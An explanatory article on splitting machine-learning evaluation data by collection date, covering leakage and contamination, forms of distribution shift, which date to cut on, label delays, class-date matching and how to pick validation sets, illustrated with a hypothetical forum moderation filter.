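# Splitting evaluation data by collection date: what it prevents, what it misses and how much it changes scores

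## What a split by collection date is meant to show

In a date split, a developer trains a machine-learning model on data from before a chosen day, called the cut date, and tests it on data from after that day. Suppose an online forum wants to detect harmful messages automatically, and its moderators have labelled every message from 2024 and 2025 as harmful or harmless. The forum's engineers choose 1 January 2025 as the cut date. They start with a base model, here a language model that another company has already trained on a very large body of text. They fine-tune this model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, here the labelled messages from 2024. They then run the fine-tuned model on the messages from 2025 and count how often it agrees with the moderators.

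The more common procedure is a random split, which pools the two years of messages, shuffles them and sets some aside for the test. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, describes the difference as one of overlap between the training and test periods, which share no days under a date split and overlap completely under a random split. Neither method puts the same comment in both sets, so anything a date split adds must come from separating the sets in time.

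### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. They use the validation set to make choices about the model, such as how long to train it, which of several versions to keep, and how high a message must score before the forum hides it. They use the test set only after those choices are final. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that which set data belong to depends on how they are used, whatever the file is called. If the forum's engineers try five thresholds on the 2025 messages and report the best result, those messages have become validation data and the engineers have no test set left.

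Each message is a triple $(x_i, y_i, t_i)$ of text, label and date. Given a cut date $T$, the test set contains the messages with $t_i > T$, and the rest are split between the training and validation sets. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) uses essentially this notation.

What the forum would like to know is the model's average error on the messages it will meet in use:

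$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(Y, f(X))]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $P$ is the distribution of future messages with their correct labels, and $L$ is the penalty for each answer (say 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise). Nobody can compute this directly, because $P$ is unknown. The average error on a test set is an unbiased estimate of it if the test items are independent draws from $P$.

Shuffling makes the test set resemble the training set, but it does not make either of them resemble $P$. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) traces the habit of random splitting to the assumption of exchangeability, which is roughly that the order of the items carries no information. For the forum, this would mean that a message from March 2024 could equally have come from November 2025. Shuffling would then lose nothing. But people train models on the past and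 use them in the future, so a random split gives the model an advantage it will not have in use. A model tested on a message from March 2025 will have trained on messages from April 2025, some of them about the same quarrel and in the same slang. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on software for detecting such problems in biomedical data, calls this temporal look-ahead.

The same difficulty can arise when collection dates aren't involved. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. Census workers had written the training digits and high-school students the official test digits. Systems that did very well on held-out digits from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students'. Yann LeCun later rearranged the collection into the MNIST dataset, putting digits from both groups in both the training and test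 sets but keeping each writer's digits in only one of them.

### Independence and generalisation

People want two things from a date split, often without distinguishing them. The first is independence, which means that the test items are not in the training data. A date split looks like an easy way to get this, since a dataset that closed yesterday cannot contain a message first written today. The second is a test of generalisation, for which the test data should differ from the training data as real future data would. LeCun's rearrangement separates the two. MNIST's test set is independent because every test digit comes from a new writer, but by design it does not test generalisation to a new population.

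The forum could end up in the same position even with a date split. Suppose its engineers test only on the first week of January 2025. Every message is new, but the members, the running arguments and the slang are the same as in late December. A good score is then decent evidence of performance over the following week, but only weak evidence for the following year.

The reverse can also happen. By the autumn of 2025 there has been an election, half the slang has changed, and the test set looks quite unlike the 2024 data. Yet one test message in ten is a scam that spammers have been posting in the forum since the summer of 2024, with a new link each time. These messages are near-copies, meaning their wording is almost identical to that of items in the training data. Their dates are correct and later than the cut, but the model has still trained on the text and its label. Accounts that post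 in both years are a less obvious example of the same problem. Hendel (2026) notes in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* that a calendar cut does not remove a unit (a person, a device, an account) from either side.

The two failures affect the result differently. Without independence, the score is too high, because the model can repeat an answer from training instead of working one out. Without generalisation, the score may be accurate but measure something other than what the forum needs. A test set can also contain both copies and real change. The copies then raise the score while the change usually lowers it, so a score that holds steady across the cut date doesn't prove that the model copes with new material.

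Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, make a similar distinction. One heading in their taxonomy covers a lack of clean separation between training and test data, which includes duplicates. Another covers test sets that don't come from the distribution the scientific claim is about, which includes training on the future to predict the past. These headings don't match independence and generalisation exactly. Kapoor and Narayanan put patients who appear in both training and test data under the second heading, because they count such overlap as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same overlap. That seems right for the forum too. Shared accounts make the test realistic if the forum means to screen the same members next year, but too easy if it hopes to sell the filter to another forum.

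### Leakage and contamination

Leakage is any route by which a model gains information about the test that it would not have in real use. Baygin and colleagues define it relative to the moment of prediction, the target population and the intended use, and they reject a universal list of forbidden variables. For example, a yearly report on the forum can legitimately use the number of complaints a message eventually received, but using that number is leakage in a filter that has to act as soon as the message is sent.

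Contamination is the narrower case in which test items, or copies of them, are in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) use the word more broadly in *Benchmark Contamination*. They also count cases where the training data include the document a test item was written from, information about the later event that settled its answer, or many items built on the same pattern. They add a further type for a model that finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web. They argue that keeping the test set private protects only against training on the items themselves.

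If a date split covers all of a model's training data, that data can't contain the outcome of an event after the cutoff. It can still contain patterns that recur in the test data. A scam written in 2025 from a 2023 template, for example, closely resembles scams the model may have trained on. Whether this undermines the test depends on the claim being tested. A forum that wants to catch spam can still rely on the result, because spammers do reuse templates. The same result would be weak evidence for a developer's claim that the model recognises unfamiliar kinds of fraud.

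### The two bodies of training data

So far the forum has dated only its own messages. A fine-tuned model has also been trained on all the data the base model's developer used, so the forum has to establish that its test messages aren't in that data either.

Suppose the engineers choose a base model with a knowledge cut-off of December 2025, meaning that, according to the developer, its training data contain little or nothing from after that date. If the forum is public, the developer's web crawl may have picked up the test messages. Even if the forum is private, the crawl will have picked up news and jokes from 2025, and articles explaining which innocent phrases had become insults that year. A filter built on 1 January 2025 would have had none of this material. The finished model has therefore been trained on text from after the cut date, even though its fine-tuning data all come from before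 it. To avoid this, the engineers could choose an older base model, or wait and test on messages from 2026.

De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in biology when they built *AssayBench*, which tests how well models predict the outcomes of CRISPR screens. These laboratory experiments alter many genes to find out which ones affect some behaviour of a cell. The researchers assigned screens published before 2021 to the training set, those from 2021 to the validation set and later ones to the test set. This split keeps the test results out of the training data for a model that learns only from the benchmark's training set, but a language model's original training text probably includes much of the literature that reported the screens. The researchers therefore added a second test set of 19 screens published after September 2025.

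*DatedGPT* (2026) instead controls when the base model's training data ends. Its developers trained twelve language models from scratch, with cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, and taught each one to follow instructions using only examples drawn from that year's training documents. The pretraining data and the instruction data therefore both stop at a known point. The models are small, at 1.3 billion parameters, so a forum that used one would give up capability in exchange for certainty about dates.

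The second body of data can leak information about the test items even when it contains none of them. The system in *SkinAdvisor* (2026) forecasts sales of "skins", cosmetic items in a video game. One of its components was pretrained on records of player activity that ran past the launch dates of the skins being forecast. Popular skins bring players back to the game, so the activity after a launch partly revealed how well the skin had sold, and the component passed this information on to the forecast. The remedy was to load, for each launch in the test, the version of every pretrained component that was available at the time of the forecast.

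Users also cannot always rely on a base model's developers to know what it was trained on. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes one such case. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions for testing models, has no training portion, but its only file has the default label "train". The software that assembled the training data selected files by label, so it included the whole test. The developers discovered this after publishing the first version of their report. They had tracked benchmark scores throughout that phase of training and had seen nothing they could distinguish from real improvement. Anyone who fine-tuned that model would have inherited the contamination, even if they had dated their own data carefully.

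### In-distribution scores, out-of-distribution scores and AUC

An in-distribution score is a model's performance on held-out data from the same source and period as its training data, which for the forum means the 2024 messages that the engineers kept back. An out-of-distribution score is performance on data from a different period, source or type, here the messages from 2025. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) arranges both kinds of score in a grid, where entry $M_{ij}$ is the performance of a model trained on everything up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$. The diagonal, where $i = j$, holds in-distribution scores, and the entries with $j > i$ hold scores on periods after the training data ends.

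*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) uses the terms "in-time" and "out-of-time" for a slightly different comparison, in which the test messages stay the same and the training data change. The in-time model trains partly on other messages from the test period, and the out-of-time model trains only on earlier ones. The difference matters if, for example, the 2025 messages are harder to judge because they contain more sarcasm. Comparing scores along a row of the grid would count that extra difficulty as a loss due to time. When both models are tested on the same messages, the difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out.

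Many of the scores that researchers report for such tests are AUCs, or areas under the curve. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains AUC as the probability that the model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the model gives three harmful messages the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful message scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. AUC does not require a threshold or depend on how common harmful messages are.

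### Three forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test data in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. The standard notation starts from two ways of factoring the joint distribution of text $X$ and label $Y$:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift, defines each form by which factor changes and which stays put.

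In input shift, also called covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. For example, people start writing "doomscrolling" and "long covid", two terms from a collection of new words that *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses to test hate-speech detectors. Moderators would still judge any given message as they did before, so the old labels remain correct. The only problem is that the model has had little or no training on the new vocabulary.

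In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ does not. Suppose an organised raid triples the share of harmful messages from 2% to 6% without changing what harmful or harmless messages look like. The filter's AUC stays the same, but other measures, such as precision (the share of flags that are correct), change. Say the filter catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Before the raid, out of a thousand messages, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 49, so its precision is about a quarter. During the raid, it correctly flags 48 and wrongly flags 47, so its precision is about half. Someone who looked only at precision might conclude that the filter had improved, although it has not changed.

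In concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes, so the same text should get a different label. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult. They also mention terms for Asian communities that grew more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, and slurs that have been growing less offensive because the people they targeted reclaimed them. Some of the labels in the old training data are now wrong, so a near-copy of a test example from 2024 would lower the model's score because the model would learn the outdated label.

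Real data seldom change in only one of these ways. "Gammon" took on a new meaning, but it also moved into political threads, which is a change in the inputs. Di Bonaventura and colleagues call such changes notoriously hard to disentangle and do not try to separate them. The classification also depends on what counts as input. If the filter received the thread title along with the message, part of what looks like a change in the meaning of "gammon" would become a change in $P(X)$. A date split contains whatever mixture of the three forms occurred that year, and the forum cannot choose among them. If nobody raided the forum in 2025, the 2025 messages contain no evidence about how the filter would do in a raid.

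## Choosing which date to use and where to cut

So far each forum message has had a single date, $t_i$, but real records often have several, which can be years apart. In an invented example, a member of a gardening site loses money to a fake charity in March 2019. She writes a warning in May, and the site publishes it in June. In February 2025 the forum buys the gardening site and imports its archive, and in April a moderator reads the warning and marks it harmless. The post now has five dates, one each for the event, writing, publication, collection and labelling. With a cut date of 1 January 2025, the post goes in the training set if the split uses any of the first three dates, and in the test set if it uses either of the last two.

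### The dates an item can carry

Software usually fills in the collection date automatically, so it is the date engineers are most likely to use without thinking. Here it would put a six-year-old post in the test set. The post uses 2019 vocabulary, and base-model developers have had years to train on it. A test set with many such posts would be a poor measure of how well the filter handles posts from 2025.

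The date of writing avoids this, but it fails when people edit their posts. A member can open a post from 2023 and paste in a new scam link in 2025, and many databases keep the original date. The publication date is the earliest day a web crawler could have copied the text, so it is the natural choice for keeping test items out of a base model's training data. It fails for reprints, which carry a new date on old text. The date of the event matters when the answer depends on the event. If a model has to predict the verdict in a 2019 court case, a 2025 article about the case is not a usefully new test item.

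For training items, the date of the label can matter more than any of these, because nobody can train on a label that doesn't exist yet. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a study of money-laundering detection on simulated payments, separates the day of each payment from the day an investigator reached a verdict on it. A label enters the training data only if the verdict came before the cut-off.

A date can also be accurate for an example's label but not for the code itself. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorts code by commit date, the day a project's developers recorded a change. Its vulnerable examples are functions as they stood just before a developer repaired them. The repair identifies the flaw, so the commit date is close to the date of the label. But the faulty code was already in the project, perhaps for years, so a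 base model whose training data ended before the commit could still have trained on it.

These failures suggest a strict rule. A training item needs its latest date before the cut, because everything about it must have been available by then, and a test item needs its earliest date after the cut. If item $i$ has dates $t_i^{(1)},\dots,t_i^{(5)}$ and the cut date is $T$, then

$$i \in \text{training} \;\text{ if }\; \max_k t_i^{(k)} < T, \qquad i \in \text{test} \;\text{ if }\; \min_k t_i^{(k)} > T$$

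The gardening post meets neither condition, so the forum would leave it out. Few datasets record enough to apply the rule in full, and many have no dates. TabReD, a benchmark of tabular data, counts 53 datasets that may drift over time but only 15 with timestamps.

Timestamps can also mislead. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing the data behind recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products. In one of its examples, MovieLens-1M, a popular set of a million film ratings, more than half of the ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, and the median user's history lasts about an hour. Presumably most people sat down once and rated films they had seen over many years, in which case the timestamps show when they entered the ratings, not when they watched the films.

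When the cut falls among items with identical timestamps, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep them together. *DynGraphAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents maintain systems for detecting anomalies such as fraud, always keeps simultaneous events in the same set. Abolfadl found that one component of the money-laundering detector was counting payments from the same millisecond as the payment it was scoring. Code reviewers had missed the error, but an automatic test caught it by changing later events and checking whether any earlier value changed.

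### One cut for everybody or one for each user

A developer can apply one cut date to all the data or a separate one to each user. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, call the single-date split a global temporal hold-out. The per-user split sorts each user's history by date and sets aside the end of it. Its extreme form, leave-one-out, tests on each user's last action and trains on all the earlier ones.

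Leave-one-out keeps each history in order but ignores the order across histories. Suppose the forum tested its filter on each member's last message, and one member left in February 2024 while another was still posting in December 2025. The filter would be tested on the February message after training on nearly two years of later messages from other members, which is the same look-ahead that a random split allows.

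Volodkevich and colleagues measured how often this happens in Diginetica, a set of browsing records from online shopping. Under leave-one-out, the training and test periods overlapped completely, and leakage from later data affected 89% of the test targets. Leakage was this common because most Diginetica users appear for a few minutes in a dataset that runs for five months, so almost any user's last click comes before many clicks by other people.

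Researchers still use the method widely. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 papers from three conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found some form of leave-one-out in 77.3% of them. An earlier count, in *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models* (2020), found it in 8 of 17 papers. Mancino and colleagues cover recommender research more broadly, with 1,497 pairings of a paper and a dataset. Leave-one-out by date accounts for 14.5% of all pairings, but for three quarters of those in sequential recommendation, where the task is to predict a user's next action.

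Leave-one-out is a reasonable choice because it matches the next-action task and tests every user. Gusak and colleagues tried a global cut that held out the latest 10% of actions for the test, and it covered only 10% to 44% of users across their eight datasets.

The leakage affects some conclusions more than others. Gusak and colleagues trained 320 configurations of three models and ranked them under several splits. Their reference was the split they consider closest to real use, a global cut after which the model predicts every later action in turn. The rank correlation with this reference, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.71 for leave-one-out and 0.83 for a global cut that tests only each user's last action. Leave-one-out therefore reordered many configurations, but its ranking of the best version of each model stayed close to the reference.

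Absolute scores can change much more. For one model on MovieLens-1M, Volodkevich and colleagues report a ranking score (from 0 to 1) of 0.186 under leave-one-out and 0.091 under a global cut. On Dressipi, a fashion dataset, the two scores were 0.132 and 0.134. The two kinds of split test different users on different days, so leakage may not explain the whole gap on MovieLens.

A global cut often falls while a user is away, which makes the user's first action after the cut unusual. On Zvuk, a music-streaming dataset, the median pause before that first action was four days, compared with 14 seconds between actions in general. Models score lower on these first actions, and Gusak and colleagues advise against using them as the target.

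Many researchers also delete test items that never occur in the training data, which removes some of the novelty that a date split is supposed to preserve. About a third of the test targets in Dressipi were new products, and when Volodkevich and colleagues left them in, the score fell from 0.134 to 0.097.

The forum will switch on one filter for all members on the same day, so the test should use a single cutoff date.

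### Gaps and late labels

The simplest date split starts the test period as soon as the training period ends. Messages on either side of the cut can belong to the same argument, so some developers leave out a period between the two, called a gap or an embargo. A gap also helps when a label depends on later events. Suppose the forum labelled each message by whether moderators banned its author within 30 days. The label of a message from 20 December would then depend on events up to 19 January, so without a gap the training labels would contain information about the test period.

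Leaving a gap between the training and test periods reduces the amount of usable data. Abolfadl first specified a 30-day gap, found that it removed 79% of the usable data, and settled on one day. A one-day gap keeps payments made in quick succession from falling on both sides of the split, but a laundering scheme that runs for a month can still have payments on both sides. The separate rule about verdict dates still keeps late labels out.

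The length of the gap also affects what the test measures. If the forum needs three months to approve and install a new filter, the training data will be at least three months old at launch, and a three-month gap reproduces that delay. Without the gap, the filter would be tested on posts closer in time to its training data than the posts it will handle after launch.

The minimum length often depends on how long labels take to settle. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists fraud that a bank confirms after a dispute, diagnoses that wait for laboratory results, and loan defaults that come months after the decision to lend. In card fraud, the true label arrives after days or weeks, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), and confirming a suspected fault in the detector can take six months or longer. *Machine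 Learning (In) Security* (2020) puts the delay for malware labels at ten days to more than two years. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues ended the data for *TESSERACT* (2018), their study of malicious Android apps, in December 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. The forum's fine-tuning records end on 31 December 2025, and each label takes 60 days to settle because authors can appeal. If $t_{\text{last}}$ is the date of the last training record and $d$ the delay, a realistic test can start no earlier than

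$$t_{\text{last}} + d = \text{31 December 2025} + 60 \text{ days} = \text{1 March 2026}$$

The engineers could not have finished training this filter before 1 March, because the last labels did not exist yet. If they tested it on January's messages, they would be measuring a filter the forum could not have had in January. To test on January, they would have to train on records up to 2 November 2025, the last ones whose labels had settled by New Year's Day. Labels for the test messages also take 60 days to settle, so if the test runs through March, the last one settles on 30 May.

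This restriction can lower scores. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) describes a study in which models performed significantly worse when trained only on vulnerabilities already known at the time of training.

*DynGraphAgentBench* divides the later data into eight consecutive windows and allows for the delay in labels. When an agent's model is tested on window 5, the agent can validate on window 3 and train on everything earlier. Window 4 goes unused because its labels have not matured.

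The time a label takes to arrive can depend on the label itself. Customers soon report fraudulent card payments, but a genuine payment usually gets its label only after a fixed period has passed, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out. If an engineer keeps only the labels that have arrived by the cut, the last weeks of training data will be mostly fraud. If the engineer counts every unreported payment as genuine, some recent frauds will be mislabelled. Waiting out the full period for both classes avoids both errors. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* states more generally that results from the labelled items are biased if the delay depends on the label or the model's decision, and otherwise only out of date.

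Some labels never arrive. In Abolfadl's simulation, an investigator checks only the payments that an older rule-based system has flagged, and all others count as legitimate. Confirmed labels cover only 14.5% of the criminal payments, and the rest would still count as legitimate after a longer gap.

### Leaving enough for the test

A later cut gives the model more and fresher training data but leaves less to test on. In the Zvuk data, Gusak and colleagues found that holding out the last 20% of actions gave a test set covering 16 days and about 10,800 listeners. Holding out the last 2.5% gave two days and 4,700 listeners, which is still a large sample of people but too short a period to measure how the model does over a whole week.

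Choosing the cutoff by percentage can also obscure how much time the test set covers. Most of the ratings in MovieLens-1M date from its first months, and Volodkevich and colleagues calculate that the latest 10% cover 76% of the dataset's timeline. Placing the cutoff after the first 90% of ratings, as is usual, would therefore give a test period of more than two years.

When one class is rare, its count matters more than the total. Abolfadl's test set has 303,129 payments but only 44 confirmed positives. The best model caught 40 of them, a recall (the share of positives found) of 0.909. If the 44 cases were independent, the standard error would be

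$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.909 \times 0.091}{44}} \approx 0.043$$

which gives a margin of roughly eight or nine percentage points either way. Payments on the same day are not really independent, so the true margin is probably wider. To allow for this, Abolfadl resamples whole days when computing the confidence intervals for the study's main score.

The same problem can affect a single type within the positive class. Li and colleagues worried about this with software vulnerabilities, which are sorted into types in a catalogue called CWE. A random split can leave a common type short of training examples, or put so many examples of a rare type in training that too few remain for testing. A single cutoff date for all types can do this too, if developers found most flaws of one type within a couple of years. Li and colleagues therefore group the functions by type, sort each group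 by commit date, and divide it 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data.

This keeps the types represented, but each type now has its own cut date. If one type's cut falls in 2018 and another's in 2022, the model trains on code from 2021 and is then tested on code from 2018. Per-user cuts have the same problem. Li and colleagues checked for direct leaks, where a repaired function is in training and its faulty version is in the test set, or where similar fixes from one commit are on both sides. They found neither. Later code could still help the model in subtler ways, such as by showing it a programming habit that spread in 2020. They also collected a second test set without this weakness, made up of 25,536 functions from commits between October 2023 and October 2024.

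For the forum, it seems safer to use a single cutoff date and count the test examples in each category separately. If the test set has only eight threats, the engineers can report that and draw no conclusion about threats.

### Giving positives and negatives the same dates

Suppose the forum had deleted its harmless messages from 2023 to save space but kept the harmful ones as evidence, and the engineers had replaced the deleted messages with harmless ones from 2024. Any word that came into use in 2024 would then be a sign of a harmless message, and the model could do well in training by learning to recognise the year.

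Pendlebury and colleagues identified this problem in malware research, where people often take malicious and benign apps from different sources. If all the malicious apps are older than some feature of Android, a classifier can treat any app that uses the feature as benign. They proposed three constraints for a fair test, which Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, restate as follows:

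- **C1:** every training app is older than every test app, or $time(s_i) < time(s_j)$ for all $s_i$ in training and $s_j$ in the test.
- **C2:** within each slot of the test period, such as a month, the malicious and benign apps come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training period.
- **C3:** the share of malware in the test, $\delta$, is close to its estimated share in real use, $\hat{\sigma}$.

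C1 is the ordinary date split, which earlier researchers had proposed. Both versions of the study measured the effect of following C1 but breaking C2. They used Drebin, a well-known malware detector, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, mismatched dates raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. On 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, they lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30.

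The same mistake raised the score in one dataset and lowered it in the other, so a developer can't correct for mismatched dates by subtracting a few points from the result. A likely explanation is that recognising an app's age helps only if the same class has the older apps in both the training and test data.

The forum's engineers can check for the problem before training anything. They can rank the training messages by date alone and compute the AUC for the label. A value far from 0.5 means that the date predicts the label. They can also count the messages in each class by month, which shows gaps that the AUC can miss. A real rise in harmful messages would show up in both checks too, so after a warning sign the engineers should examine how the forum gathered the data.

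C3 matters because, as with the raid on the forum, the mix of classes alone can change a score. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin on data that were 90% malware, its F1 was 0.45 on a test with 10% malware and 0.94 on a test with 90%. They set malware's share of the test data at about 10%, after finding estimates for Android between 6% and 18.8%. A developer may adjust the mix in the training data to improve the model, but the mix in the test data has to match real use.

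### The split in RATIO

*RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) gives a recent example of a complete date split. Its benchmark gives a search model a sentence from a computer science paper, and the model has to find another sentence that addresses the problem, states the idea more broadly, or gives a specific instance. The answers come from the papers themselves. When an author follows a problem with "To address this issue", the rest of that sentence is the correct answer. Each pair of sentences takes the publication date of its paper.

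| Part | Publication dates | Sentences to search |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2015 to September 2025 | 13.8 million |
| Validation | October to December 2025 | 361,000 |
| Test | January to May 2026 | 404,000 |

All the test papers appeared after the public release of every model tested. The release date is a safer boundary than a reported knowledge cut-off, which may be wrong, because a developer cannot have trained a released model on papers that came out later. The publication date is still a weak point, because if a paper from January 2026 had circulated as a draft the previous autumn, a model released in December 2025 could have been trained on it.

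The sentences to search come from the same period as the queries, so the wrong answers are as new to the model as the right ones. Sharon and Hope leave no gap between the three parts. They don't need one to wait for labels, since a paper's authors supply the label as they write, but papers from neighbouring months may still share topics.

The rarest task is short of test items even in a benchmark with three million pairs. Five months of papers yielded 1,410 pairs for the broader-statements task, and 584 of them passed the quality filter, compared with 9,668 for the task of addressing a problem.

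In pilot experiments, splits that ignored time gave substantially higher scores. Sharon and Hope consider this consistent with the models having trained on the evaluation texts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on papers from the same months as the test papers could also have raised the scores, and the pilot result alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

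## Dividing the earlier data into training and validation sets

The forum's 2025 messages are the test set, but the engineers still have to divide the 2024 messages into a training set and a validation set. They save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each pass through the training data and keep the one with the best validation score. They could validate on messages from the last three months of 2024 or on a random 25% of the year's messages.

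The usual argument for validating on the last three months of the earlier data is that the filter will have to judge messages written after its training data ends, so the engineers should keep the version that does best on such messages. A random validation set comes from the same weeks as the training set, so a model can also score well on it by learning the details of a quarrel that ended in May. Sharon and Hope validated RATIO on the three months before the test period, and *TabReD* (2024) also uses late validation for its eight datasets.

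The drawback is that the newest messages, which probably resemble the test most, don't go into training.

### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye kept TabReD's test sets, which all come from after the cut date, and changed only how the earlier data was divided. Replacing late validation with random validation improved test performance by an average of 2.17% across eleven types of model. This percentage measures the relative rise in AUC where the model predicts a class and the relative fall in error where it predicts a number. All eleven types improved on average, but not on every dataset. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, AUC rose from 0.576 to 0.620 at predicting whether shoppers would redeem an offer, but fell from 0.863 to 0.845 at predicting loan defaults.

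Cai and Ye explain the overall gain by two quantities. Training lag is the time between the end of the training data and the start of the test. Validation bias is the mismatch between how far the validation set lies from the training data and how far the test set does. If $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ are the gaps between the training data and each of the other two sets, one simple way to put a number on the bias is

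$$\text{validation bias} = |\,g_{\text{test}} - g_{\text{val}}\,|$$

To separate the two, Cai and Ye compared four splits, (a) to (d), using three models. The table below applies their design to the forum's 2024 messages. The months are illustrative, but the gains are Cai and Ye's averages over the three models.

| Split | Training | Validation | Unused | Training lag | Validation bias | Gain over (c) |
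|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Jan–Jun | Oct–Dec | Jul–Sep | 6 months | 3 months | 0.6% |
| (b) | Apr–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | 3 months | 3 months | 2.2% |
| (c) | Jan–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | 6 months | 6 months | – |
| (d) | Apr–Sep | Jan–Mar | Oct–Dec | 3 months | 3 months | 1.3% |

Splits (a) and (b) have the same validation set and differ only in when the training data ends. Moving the training data closer in time to the test data improved performance by 1.62% on average. The gain was largest for ModernNCA, at 2.19%. This model makes each prediction by looking up similar training examples, so it depends directly on having recent ones.

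Splits (a) and (c) have the same training data, and the later validation set gave a gain of 0.59%. Late validation therefore picks better models, as is usually argued, but in these experiments the newest data was more useful for training.

In Cai and Ye's detailed results, however, about three quarters of the gain from a shorter lag came from one dataset, of Russian house prices. The average gain on the other seven was roughly half a percent, and all three models got slightly worse on weather prediction. Recent data presumably matters most when the quantity being predicted, such as the price level, keeps moving in one direction.

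Split (d) validates on data older than the training data. It did 0.91% worse than (b), a smaller loss than the 1.62% gained by shortening the lag. Cai and Ye therefore propose training up to the cut date and validating on the oldest data. For the forum, this means validating on January to March 2024 and training on April to December, which reduces the lag to zero.

This split matched random validation on average performance (a gain of 2.18% over TabReD's late validation) and gave much steadier results. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 17% on average, against 154% with random validation. Part of that difference arises because the figure for random validation includes variation between three random draws as well as between the fifteen training runs on each. Variation between draws still matters to a developer who makes only one, because the result depends on which draw they get.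 The increase with random validation also varies widely by model, from almost zero for two of the neural networks to 616% for LightGBM, another tree-based method.

Validating on the past works only if the data changes about as much going three months back as going three months forward. Cai and Ye found that the distance between data from different periods depended mainly on how far apart the periods were. The assumption failed worst on the house prices and the shopping offers, where records arrive so unevenly that equal numbers of them cover very different lengths of time. The forum also calls for caution because messages from January 2024 can show whether the filter still recognises old slang, but not how well it handles words missing from its training data.

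### When a random validation set does harm

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, found a case where late validation clearly wins. They trained models on eight datasets, increasing the training set from 10,000 examples to around ten million. For each size they kept the training data the same and changed only the validation set, which came either from the training period or from data with the same kind of shift as the test. (The shift was one of time in seven datasets and of search queries in the eighth.)

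When the validation data came from the training period, enlarging the training set beyond about a million examples made neural networks worse on the shifted test data on several tasks, even as their in-distribution scores improved. When the validation data was also shifted, test performance mostly held steady or improved. LightGBM showed the same pattern, but more mildly. Network size may be one reason the neural networks got worse. In-distribution validation favoured larger networks as the data grew, but on shifted data, going beyond a moderate size brought little consistent benefit.

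This is compatible with Cai and Ye's result. Random validation helped in their experiments because it made recent records available for training. Rubachev and colleagues held the training data fixed, so random validation lost that advantage and kept only the weakness of choosing a model on data that hasn't shifted. Cai and Ye's datasets were also smaller, with 28,000 to 424,000 records.

A compromise is to validate on several periods. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HyperTime*, divide the earlier data into $K$ consecutive periods and take a validation set from each. For a group of settings $c$ with loss $L_k(c)$ in period $k$, they compute

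$$L_{\text{avg}}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(c), \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(c) = \max_k L_k(c)$$

One way to choose between settings is to keep those whose average loss over past periods is within a small tolerance of the best, then pick the one with the lowest loss in its worst period. Suppose one version of a forum's filter has error rates of 5%, 5%, 5% and 9% in the four quarters of 2024, and another has 6%, 6%, 6% and 6.2%. The averages are 6% and 6.05%, so with a tolerance of 1% the engineers would choose the second. The method relies on at least one past period resembling the future. It is meant for near-ties like this one, where the choice can matter a good deal. On an electricity dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that settings with almost the same validation loss could have very different losses on later data.

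This doesn't justify using a random test set. Cai and Ye could tell that random validation helped only because they measured the result on later records. A random sample of 2024 records can work as a validation set because it can help engineers choose a good model, but it may not show how well that model will perform in use, which is the purpose of a test set.

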